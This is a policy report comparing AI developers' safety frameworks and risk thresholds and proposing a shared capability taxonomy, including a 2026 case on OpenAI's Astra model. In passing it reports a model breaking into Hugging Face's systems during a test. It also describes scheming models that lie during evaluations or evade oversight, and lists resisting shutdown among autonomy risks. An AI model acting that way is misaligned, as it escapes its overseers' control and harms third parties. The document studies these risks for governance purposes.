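# Harmonising AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks through shared information exchange

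## What company safety frameworks are and what harmonising them means

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company chose its own danger levels and tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether two companies' models are equally safe just because both are "below the threshold". Harmonising the frameworks means agreeing on a common minimum and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Companies and governments would need to exchange safety information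 regularly to do this.

### How a framework works

The details differ between companies, but the process is much the same. A company names a risk, sets a capability threshold, tests the model against it, then applies safeguards or stops. OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows each step.

The risk is that someone with only a basic technical background uses a model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI tracks a danger of this kind only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to the harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

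A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company treats the danger as real. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" when it gives a novice substantial help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" when, roughly, it could help an expert make a dangerous new biological agent or could carry out the whole process without human involvement.

The next element is evaluations, which test what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced models, describes several kinds that companies use. In one kind, biologists help write questions, and testers compare the model's answers with those of experts. In another, called an uplift trial, novices attempt a task with the model's help, and testers judge how much it helped. A poor result is hard to interpret,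 since the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Testers who apply Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore try to give the model the extra tools and computing time that a determined attacker might add. The company also sets an "alert threshold" short of the real one, because a model could otherwise cross the real threshold between rounds of tests.

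If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to outsiders. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run it. If the model reaches Critical, the 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

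OpenAI has since placed a model at the top level for the first time, though in cybersecurity and not in biology. It announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that its model Astra met the Critical threshold and that this called for stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). There may be good reasons for the rewrite, but the same company had set the threshold, decided that the model met it, and was free to change the rules in the weeks when the model was reaching it.

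### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic's was the first, taking effect on 19 September, and Anthropic (2026) says it was meant as an example other companies might draw on. OpenAI adopted its framework later that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates the first version of the company's framework to 17 May 2024.

Four days later, the British and South Korean governments opened an AI summit in Seoul by announcing that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including the large American developers, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China.

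The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, committed each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it had chosen them, take input from trusted outsiders such as its home government, and monitor how close its models had come to them. A company that could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds would not develop or deploy that model at all.

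The signatories promised much less on information sharing. They agreed "to work toward information sharing", but didn't specify what they would share, with whom or by when. They also said they should give details they could not publish to trusted actors, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

The commitments also did not make the thresholds comparable. A signatory could define a threshold by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Two companies could therefore fully meet the commitments with thresholds that nobody could compare. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, raised this problem in the UK government's same-day release, saying that thresholds "need to be interoperable". In the same release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation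 would have to accompany them.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. Ten came from the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were not on the list. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Several companies therefore left the promise to stop, the most striking part of the Seoul text, out of their own policies.

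The frameworks are now only partly voluntary. California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit these requirements. Developers still largely choose their own thresholds. The Californian provision that METR reproduces refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and does not set a level.

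### Why one company's framework protects little by itself

Suppose a company's model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the company effectively blocks requests for that help. A rival sells an equally capable model that blocks hardly any of them. Someone who wants to do harm will use the rival's model. The careful company has spent money and annoyed some legitimate users, but the chance of an attack is about the same as before.

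The companies make this argument themselves. Google DeepMind writes that its adoption of certain safeguards would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic has gone furthest, rebuilding its policy around this point. Early versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced those versions in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company now keeps one list of what it plans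 to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

OpenAI considers marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. In April 2025 it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Google DeepMind also allows for marginal risk when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

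That reasoning can be sound for a single release and still be bad for the industry. Once a second company has relaxed its safeguards because of the first, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI attached conditions meant to prevent this: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". It is unclear from that sentence what the safeguards would be more protective than, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met each condition.

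The collective-action argument seems strong for misuse by outsiders, with one important exception. When only one company has reached some level of capability, it provides real protection by holding back until another company catches up. Anthropic accepts this and promises to delay development and deployment where necessary if it has a significant lead. The argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside a company, such as a model that sabotages the work of the staff who rely on it, because safeguards against them reduce the danger from the company's own model whatever its rivals do.

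The argument also invites suspicion, because it gives a company a respectable reason to loosen a burdensome promise. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". But the old promise was less binding than it looked. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that earlier versions of the policy already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

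If the argument holds even in part, companies need information about one another. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay its own work until it can. To keep this promise, Anthropic needs to know how far its rivals have reduced risk, but it admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether the condition holds.

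### What harmonisation is, and what it is not

This report uses "harmonising" as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does, to mean setting a common minimum and a shared procedure for measuring it. Any company may still set stricter thresholds for itself.

Harmonising frameworks requires both a shared test and an agreed threshold, as an invented example shows. Company A strengthens its safeguards when a model scores 40 per cent on A's own biology test, and company B does so at 70 per cent on a different test. Nobody can tell from these figures which company is stricter, because the tests may differ in difficulty. Suppose both companies' models then take the same test, with the same tools and time, and it shows that A acts at a score of 50 and B at 65. If the companies have agreed to act by 60, B has to lower its threshold and A can keep its own. They could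 not have applied the agreed figure without a shared test, but the test alone would not have obliged B to change.

A and B can harmonise their frameworks and still keep their own names for the levels, track extra risks that the other ignores, and choose different safeguards. Companies could also agree on a common minimum without a binding law, and outsiders could then compare and audit them. Enforcement, as Anterola and colleagues note, would have to wait for an oversight body with the power to inspect and to impose consequences. Conversely, a law that requires every developer to publish its own thresholds is binding but harmonises little.

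Harmonising frameworks is expected to reduce the pressure on companies to cut corners. Anterola and colleagues argue that when thresholds are impossible to compare or audit, a company can release a model quickly and widely while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors, who then feel pressure to match it. A common minimum would remove some of that pressure but not all of it, because a company that chose to be stricter than the minimum would still bear the burden alone.

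Developers disagree about how much they can specify in advance. Anthropic doubts that it can now specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it prefers to ask each developer for a strong argument that its systems are safe. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and proposes that third parties judge them. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules, "including standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom. Anterola and colleagues start from measurable quantities, whereas Anthropic starts from arguments that need independent assessment. Both approaches require someone outside the companies to see evidence from several of them and hold it to one standard.

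### Three routes for exchanging information

Safety information can pass from company to company, from company to government, and from government to government. All three routes exist in some form.

AI companies can already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This is the most direct way for one developer to learn what another has found, but it requires competitors to confide in each other.

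When the Seoul signatories spoke of details too sensitive to publish, they had in mind sharing them with governments, and some laws now require part of this sharing. A government that receives reports from several developers could compare them without revealing one company's secrets to another. But it can do this only for companies that report to it, and the Seoul signatories alone are spread across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

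As part of the third route, 27 nations agreed at the end of the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds for advanced AI, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024). The Paris Call of November 2026 is also part of this route.

The complete regime, in which a common list of capabilities, a common minimum and standing rules of exchange work together across companies and countries, was still only a proposal in December 2026. Anterola and colleagues present their work as a method for comparison and audit, not a finished set of validated figures. Anthropic's list for the industry consists of recommendations. OpenAI has also called on the leading developers to adopt common safety standards, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold, according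 to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The standards are meant to keep careful companies from losing out commercially, but the other developers would still have to agree to them.

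## Lining up the companies' thresholds

The simplest way to compare the frameworks is to check which parts each one contains. METR did this in its survey of twelve policies. Nine included capability thresholds, and the same number included conditions for halting deployment. All twelve described some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or by outsiders. Eleven covered protecting model weights, but only seven companies said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it.

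These totals make the policies look more alike than they are. The nine companies that set capability thresholds include Magic, which develops coding models, but the nine that gave conditions for halting deployment include the South Korean company Naver instead. NVIDIA gave conditions for halting development but set no capability thresholds. Only six companies appear on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

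Counting also treats a policy that only mentions a risk the same as one that sets a limit. METR lists cyber operations among the risks that Anthropic's May 2025 policy covered. Anthropic discussed them in that policy but wrote that the threshold and the safeguards "are not clear at present" (quoted by Anterola and colleagues).

Companies can also use the same label for different levels of risk, so finding out which is stricter requires reading the definitions. Microsoft and OpenAI both have levels called High and Critical for biological weapons. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI's nearest level, for a model that enables a novice to create a known threat, is High.

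### The current wording

Companies revise their frameworks so often that comparisons quickly go out of date. Anterola and colleagues published their comparison on 20 July 2026, using OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from February 2026. By then, two of the three companies had already issued newer versions.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. It left the cyber threshold unchanged but added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might undermine human control, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's framework had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, with the same chapters as the February version.

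OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it placed Astra at that level under the two cyber conditions of April 2025. At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky a system is. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

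Under Californian law, the document that counts as the company's framework is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, although OpenAI classified Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

The table paraphrases the thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the three risks that METR found most often in the policies.

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: the model removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. | One level: the model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
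| Biological weapons | High: the model enables a novice to create a known threat. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it completes the whole production process without human help. | Tracked: the model helps people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant but not severe harm. Critical: it helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
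| Automated AI research | High: the model has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: it fully automates AI research. | Acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation: it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. |

Anthropic is hard to fit into such a table. Earlier versions of its framework tied each capability level to a set of required safeguards, as GovAI explains, but the February 2026 rewrite replaced them. The rewrite also dropped cyber operations as a category, and Anthropic never settled the cyber threshold it had left open in 2025. Anterola and colleagues say that Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities but has not committed to adding safeguards in response to any result.

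### One model, two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describes how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Suppose a model can break into reasonably well-defended company networks from start to finish without human help. OpenAI would rate it High, regardless of who might use it or how much damage they might do. Google DeepMind would still have to estimate the added harm. If criminal gangs can already break into these networks and are limited by the difficulty of laundering ransoms, the model would save them labour but add little harm, so it would stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. If thousands of people used the model to break into networks they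 could never have breached without it, it would cross both companies' thresholds.

Differences between the thresholds matter because the thresholds determine what each company has promised to do. In cyber, a model at OpenAI's High level must have safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches none of Google DeepMind's levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable for both development and release. The gap may be smaller in practice, since Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, as part of its normal development. But an outsider could not hold the company to any particular safeguard.

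OpenAI's threshold isn't always the easier one to cross. A model might add severe harm by helping one skilled group make an attack on a power grid far more destructive, without automating whole operations or increasing the number of attacks.

Anterola and colleagues think the two thresholds are close enough to harmonise, because both roughly describe help that makes large attacks on defended targets possible. They propose estimating expected harm from evidence about a model's abilities. That seems reasonable, but the estimate also depends on facts about criminals and their victims that cannot be learned by testing the model. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies, and conclude that harmonisation at that level is not currently possible.

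### What the other frameworks would have required for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's classification of Astra in September 2026 is a real case for comparing the companies' thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI published some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating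 system, and it found unknown flaws in both. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a file, and an operating system attack that gave an ordinary user full control.

These strong results did not settle the classification by themselves. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI says it considered its investigation as a whole. Another company with the same threshold and results could have asked for tests on more systems before calling the model Critical.

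OpenAI's rule on halting development also applied once Astra was classified as Critical. The company had already paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI attributed the pause, which came largely before the classification, to the Hugging Face incident.

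Before release, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers.

If Google DeepMind had built Astra, it would first have had to decide whether the model would add severe harm. It would probably have concluded that it would, because its threshold applies to a model without additional safeguards, and severe harm seems likely if anyone could use Astra without them to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. However, OpenAI's tests measure only what Astra can do, not how many attackers would use it or how much damage they would cause.

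Google DeepMind would then have had to write a safety case and have an internal body approve it before release. For the model's weights, the framework recommends "security level 2+", which is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, though the company may accept another level it judges adequate. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, not for internal use or further development. While it worked out those safeguards, Google DeepMind could therefore have kept training a model that triggers a halt at OpenAI.

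The two companies also separate the risks differently. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra have to cover both use by criminals and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold covers only misuse, and a separate tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers a model's own unauthorised actions. A model reaches that level when it can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Astra might have reached that level too, but its exploit scores alone would not have shown this. If it had, Google DeepMind would have had to reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model.

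Anthropic's policy of February 2026 would have required nothing specific in response to the cyber results, because it has no cyber threshold. The company relies more on written risk reports, which its policy provides for outsiders to review. It had begun working this way under its older policy. According to Anthropic, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic might well have restricted a model like Astra as strictly as OpenAI did, or delayed it under its promise to hold back when it has a significant lead. But nobody outside the company could have predicted which test result would make it do so.

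### Biology and automated research

The three companies' thresholds look closer in biology, because all three companies have described a model that helps people who would struggle to make a weapon alone. But they classify those people differently. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field as a novice. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google DeepMind classifies people by resources rather than training. A trained microbiologist with little money would count as a low-resourced actor at Google DeepMind but not as a novice at OpenAI. A model that helped only such people, and only with known weapons, could therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold without reaching either of OpenAI's.

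The thresholds also differ in the task involved. OpenAI's High level covers only creating a threat, while Anthropic's old threshold required the model to help people make or obtain a weapon and also use it. A model that gave good laboratory advice but couldn't help with releasing a pathogen could have crossed OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two biological levels, but the levels do not correspond. OpenAI's lower level covers help for novices, and its higher level covers new threats and fully automated production. Anthropic's old policy also had a higher level, for substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Google DeepMind put its second level below its main one, for attacks that would be serious but not catastrophic.

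The companies also compare the model with different baselines. OpenAI's baseline for biology is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, whereas Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For a chatbot that gives laboratory advice, the two probably lead to much the same answer today. But a laboratory instrument first sold in 2023 would seem to belong to Google DeepMind's baseline and not to OpenAI's, so the baselines will differ more as other technology improves.

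OpenAI and Google DeepMind both base their thresholds for automated research partly on the speed of progress. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it produces a generational improvement, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and can keep this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the company would see it only after the acceleration had begun. It therefore also counts a model as Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has the same delay, since a model reaches it only once people have used it to speed up AI development. Its automation level does not have this delay, but it includes a condition on cost, so a model that could replace a Google research team at ten times the team's cost would not reach it.

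Each company compares models with its own researchers, so the same model could cross a threshold at one company and not at the other. Google DeepMind also says it may use its own progress to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. That progress is probably better evidence than a benchmark, but outsiders cannot reproduce it and would need the company to share it.

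Even so, automated research may be the easiest of the three risks to harmonise. Anterola and colleagues find that a common minimum based on the rate of AI progress would cover all three companies' wording.

### Five kinds of mismatch

The differences between the frameworks fall into five kinds, which need different remedies.

- A category is missing. Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is one example, and manipulation is another. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. No method of conversion can help here, because there is nothing to convert. The company has to adopt a threshold.
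- One company describes a capability and the other an outcome. To compare them, someone has to estimate who would use the model and how much harm they would do, and this estimate can be wrong even if the tests are good.
- The comparison baselines differ, sometimes within one framework. OpenAI uses 2021 for biology and 2024 for automated research, and Anterola and colleagues found no baseline in its cyber levels. Companies could remove much of this mismatch by agreeing on a date and on what counts as an existing tool.
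- The number of levels differs. This matters less than it seems, because only levels that oblige a company to act need a counterpart elsewhere. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions, while Microsoft still has four levels.
- The same danger triggers different safeguards. If a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind would need safeguards before external release and high-risk internal use, and it recommends very strong security for the weights, but it could continue development before its deployment safeguards were ready. Even if both companies adopted the same threshold, outsiders would know when each had to act but not how much protection would follow.

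## Designing a common capability taxonomy

A common capability taxonomy would give companies one list of dangerous capabilities to match their thresholds to. Its designers must decide which risks to include, what each entry describes, how many levels to set and who updates the list.

### Which risks to include

Developers already largely agree on which risks suit a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of such risks. These closely match OpenAI's five conditions, except that the Forum does not require that tests can measure the relevant capability. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) reports that Meta's conditions are also similar.

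There is less agreement on how severe the harm must be. The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as its example of large-scale economic damage, whereas OpenAI's definition starts at hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would count for the Forum but not for OpenAI. A common taxonomy needs one figure, which could come from the British government's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites. The register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

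The Forum sees a consensus emerging on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes models that act against human intentions and models that automate AI research. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires signatories to assess roughly the same three risks, plus harmful manipulation. The simplest starting taxonomy would list the three shared domains and manipulation, and let companies leave the manipulation entry blank if their frameworks don't cover it. OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its framework, would not have to restore it, but outsiders would see that it was missing.

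A list of capabilities cannot cover everything that makes a model dangerous. The Code lists capabilities, such as evading human oversight, separately from "propensities", such as resisting changes to a model's goals. A model that can evade oversight may never try to. A capability taxonomy therefore works better for misuse by people than for loss of control, which depends as much on the model's propensities as on its capabilities.

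### Broad capability levels

The designers could keep the kind of unit companies use now, a general description such as "helps a novice create a known biological threat". Boards and governments can understand such descriptions, and testers can check some of them directly with uplift trials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives an example from biology that compares a group given the model with a group given only web search. Such trials need human participants, so a company can't easily repeat one for every new model version.

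Broad levels are vaguely worded. OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a model provided it. It is also unclear how the levels relate to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 20 per cent for how well it defines its risk tolerance, partly because it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm. Ziosi and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the levels within a framework are comparable, so a High rating in cyber may not mean the same risk as a High rating in biology. A model below a broad level could also be one small improvement away from it or several years away.

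### Precursory capabilities

A precursory capability is a simpler skill that a model must have before it can have a given dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, took the idea from the event trees that nuclear engineers use to describe how accidents develop. They include a skill only if the dangerous act would be impossible without it (a "but for" test). In their example, a thief who wants to rob a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools and good hand-eye coordination. Many harmless people have good coordination, but someone who can also pick locks is much closer to being able to rob the vault.

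Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead towards a red line. They sketch the zones for one danger, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model must be able to reason about itself and the people who can affect it before it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if those people discover them. Closer to the red line, it can lie about its goals during tests, and closer still, it can do so under strong oversight.

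Pistillo (2025) proposes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that companies replace their own capability levels with a standard list of precursory capabilities. Each company would identify which of these it presumes too dangerous without protection, and commit in advance to what it will do when a model has them.

This short chain for cyberattacks is only an illustration, and no company or standards body has adopted it. It ends with a model that breaks into a reasonably well-defended company network without human help, using a software flaw nobody has reported.

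1. The model can work out how unfamiliar software behaves.
2. It can find an unreported flaw in that software.
3. It can turn the flaw into a working attack.
4. It can use the attack on a live network and spread from the first computer to others without detection.
5. It can plan and complete the whole operation by itself.

Steps 2 to 4 roughly follow the stages in the Code's description of cyber risk, although the Code does not link them in a chain.

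Testers can often check a single step with few resources. ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI ran on Astra, covers only step 3, because testers supply the flaws. If a model really cannot do step 3, it cannot complete the operation alone by this route. If it can, it is closer to completing the operation, but testers still have to find out whether it can do step 4.

The "but for" test works less well when people are involved, because a person can supply the skill that the model lacks. A criminal who has already bought details of an unreported flaw needs help only with step 3. A model that fails step 2 could therefore be harmless on its own but very useful to him. For misuse, a chain has to cover what the model and its likely users can do together, which is harder to test.

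### Risk tiers based on harm scenarios

A taxonomy could instead start from the harm, as developers do in the threat modelling described by the Frontier Model Forum. Analysts might begin with a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, work out how a model could help someone carry it out, and identify the tasks and abilities involved. Meta similarly sorts models into Moderate, High or Critical according to whether they could enable a catastrophe under the planned release conditions. The same model could therefore fall into a lower tier if only vetted users can access it than if anyone can download its weights.

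This approach makes it easier to check whether a capability matters and to compare a cyber risk with a biological one. But the tiers have the same weakness as Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, because both depend on estimates of what attackers would do. The Forum notes that numerical estimates often come from experts' judgement rather than historical data.

Under the Code, each signatory writes scenarios for each risk and then defines measurable tiers of model capability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories must set these tiers in advance, so they cannot freely adjust them just before a release. Each signatory still decides how much risk to accept. The second draft of the Code, which Pistillo quotes, came closer to a common taxonomy by calling for tiers defined, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". In the final Code,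 each signatory defines and justifies its own tiers.

Tiers based on harm also need a baseline, and the Forum treats the choice as unresolved. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, is easy to apply consistently but may hold back a careful company while others go ahead. Comparing each model with whatever is already available may lead to "risk creep", in which small increases add up although none crosses a threshold. A fixed baseline seems better for a shared list, because otherwise an unchanged model could drop to a lower tier when a rival released something similar. Companies could still consider marginal risk when they decide whether to release a model.

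### Combining the units and setting the levels

The designers could combine these units, using harm scenarios to decide which dangers to list, precursory capabilities to test how close a model is to posing them, and a few broad levels to set when companies must act. In the cyber chain, a company might have to notify others when its model reaches step 3, add safeguards before release at step 4, and halt development at step 5.

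The taxonomy's levels would cover only when a model becomes dangerous without extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum separates this from the company's later decision about whether the model, with safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. If the taxonomy mixed the two, a strong model with good safeguards could receive the same rating as a weak model with none.

Companies now use few levels, and Amazon has only one threshold per risk, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Three or four levels would probably be enough for a common taxonomy, because a level is useful only if reaching it requires action. The taxonomy should also include levels above those that current models have reached. The Code requires at least one such tier for each risk. Astra has already reached the higher of OpenAI's two cyber levels, so a taxonomy that copied them could not distinguish Astra from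 a far more capable successor.

### Matching thresholds to the list

To match a threshold to the taxonomy, a company would break it down into the ability it describes, the people or targets involved, the amount of human help and the baseline. It would then find the nearest entries and state whether its own threshold is the same, stricter, looser or only partly covered.

In the cyber chain, for example, OpenAI would match its High level to steps 2 and 3 or to step 5, because a model can reach that level either by automating the discovery and use of flaws or by carrying out whole operations. Its Critical level, which refers to unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, goes beyond every step, so the chain needs another entry. Google DeepMind could not match its threshold until it had decided which step would add severe harm. Anthropic would leave every entry blank because it has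 no cyber threshold.

Matching should be easier where companies have already divided a danger into similar components. Pistillo and Stix list the components of autonomy that three companies used in 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included acquiring resources and making or sustaining copies of the model, and Anthropic and OpenAI also included resisting shutdown.

Shared entries would also let companies use one another's findings. Suppose company A discovers that its new model can do step 3 once testers give it a debugging tool. If A tells company B only that the model is "High", B learns little, because B may define High differently. If A names the step and the tool, B knows what to test in its own model and how.

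A finding that a model is safe is harder to reuse than a finding of danger. Under the Code, a company can skip some checks, such as outside evaluation, if its model is similar to one already judged safe and it knows enough about that model to compare the two. The Code assumes a company has this knowledge of its own models and of models whose full details it can see, including the weights, but rivals will rarely share those details. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar rule for medical devices, where a manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically assess how the differences could create hazards. B can therefore use A's discovery of a danger to decide where to look, but cannot conclude that its own model is safe because A found no danger.

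### Who should maintain the list

| Possible maintainer | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Fast: it published four technical reports between April and August 2025 | Its members build and test the models | Weak: its members would write the list used to judge them |
| CAISI and its parent, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Probably faster than an international body, because other countries need not agree | CAISI tests advanced models, and NIST develops measurement standards | Separate from the companies, but subject to changes in US policy |
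| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Slow: a new ISO standard usually takes about three years | Strong in risk management, less so in advanced AI | Strong: industry, academia and governments take part |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Probably slow, because they also work by consensus | They have a joint AI committee | Separate from the companies, but they represent only Europe |

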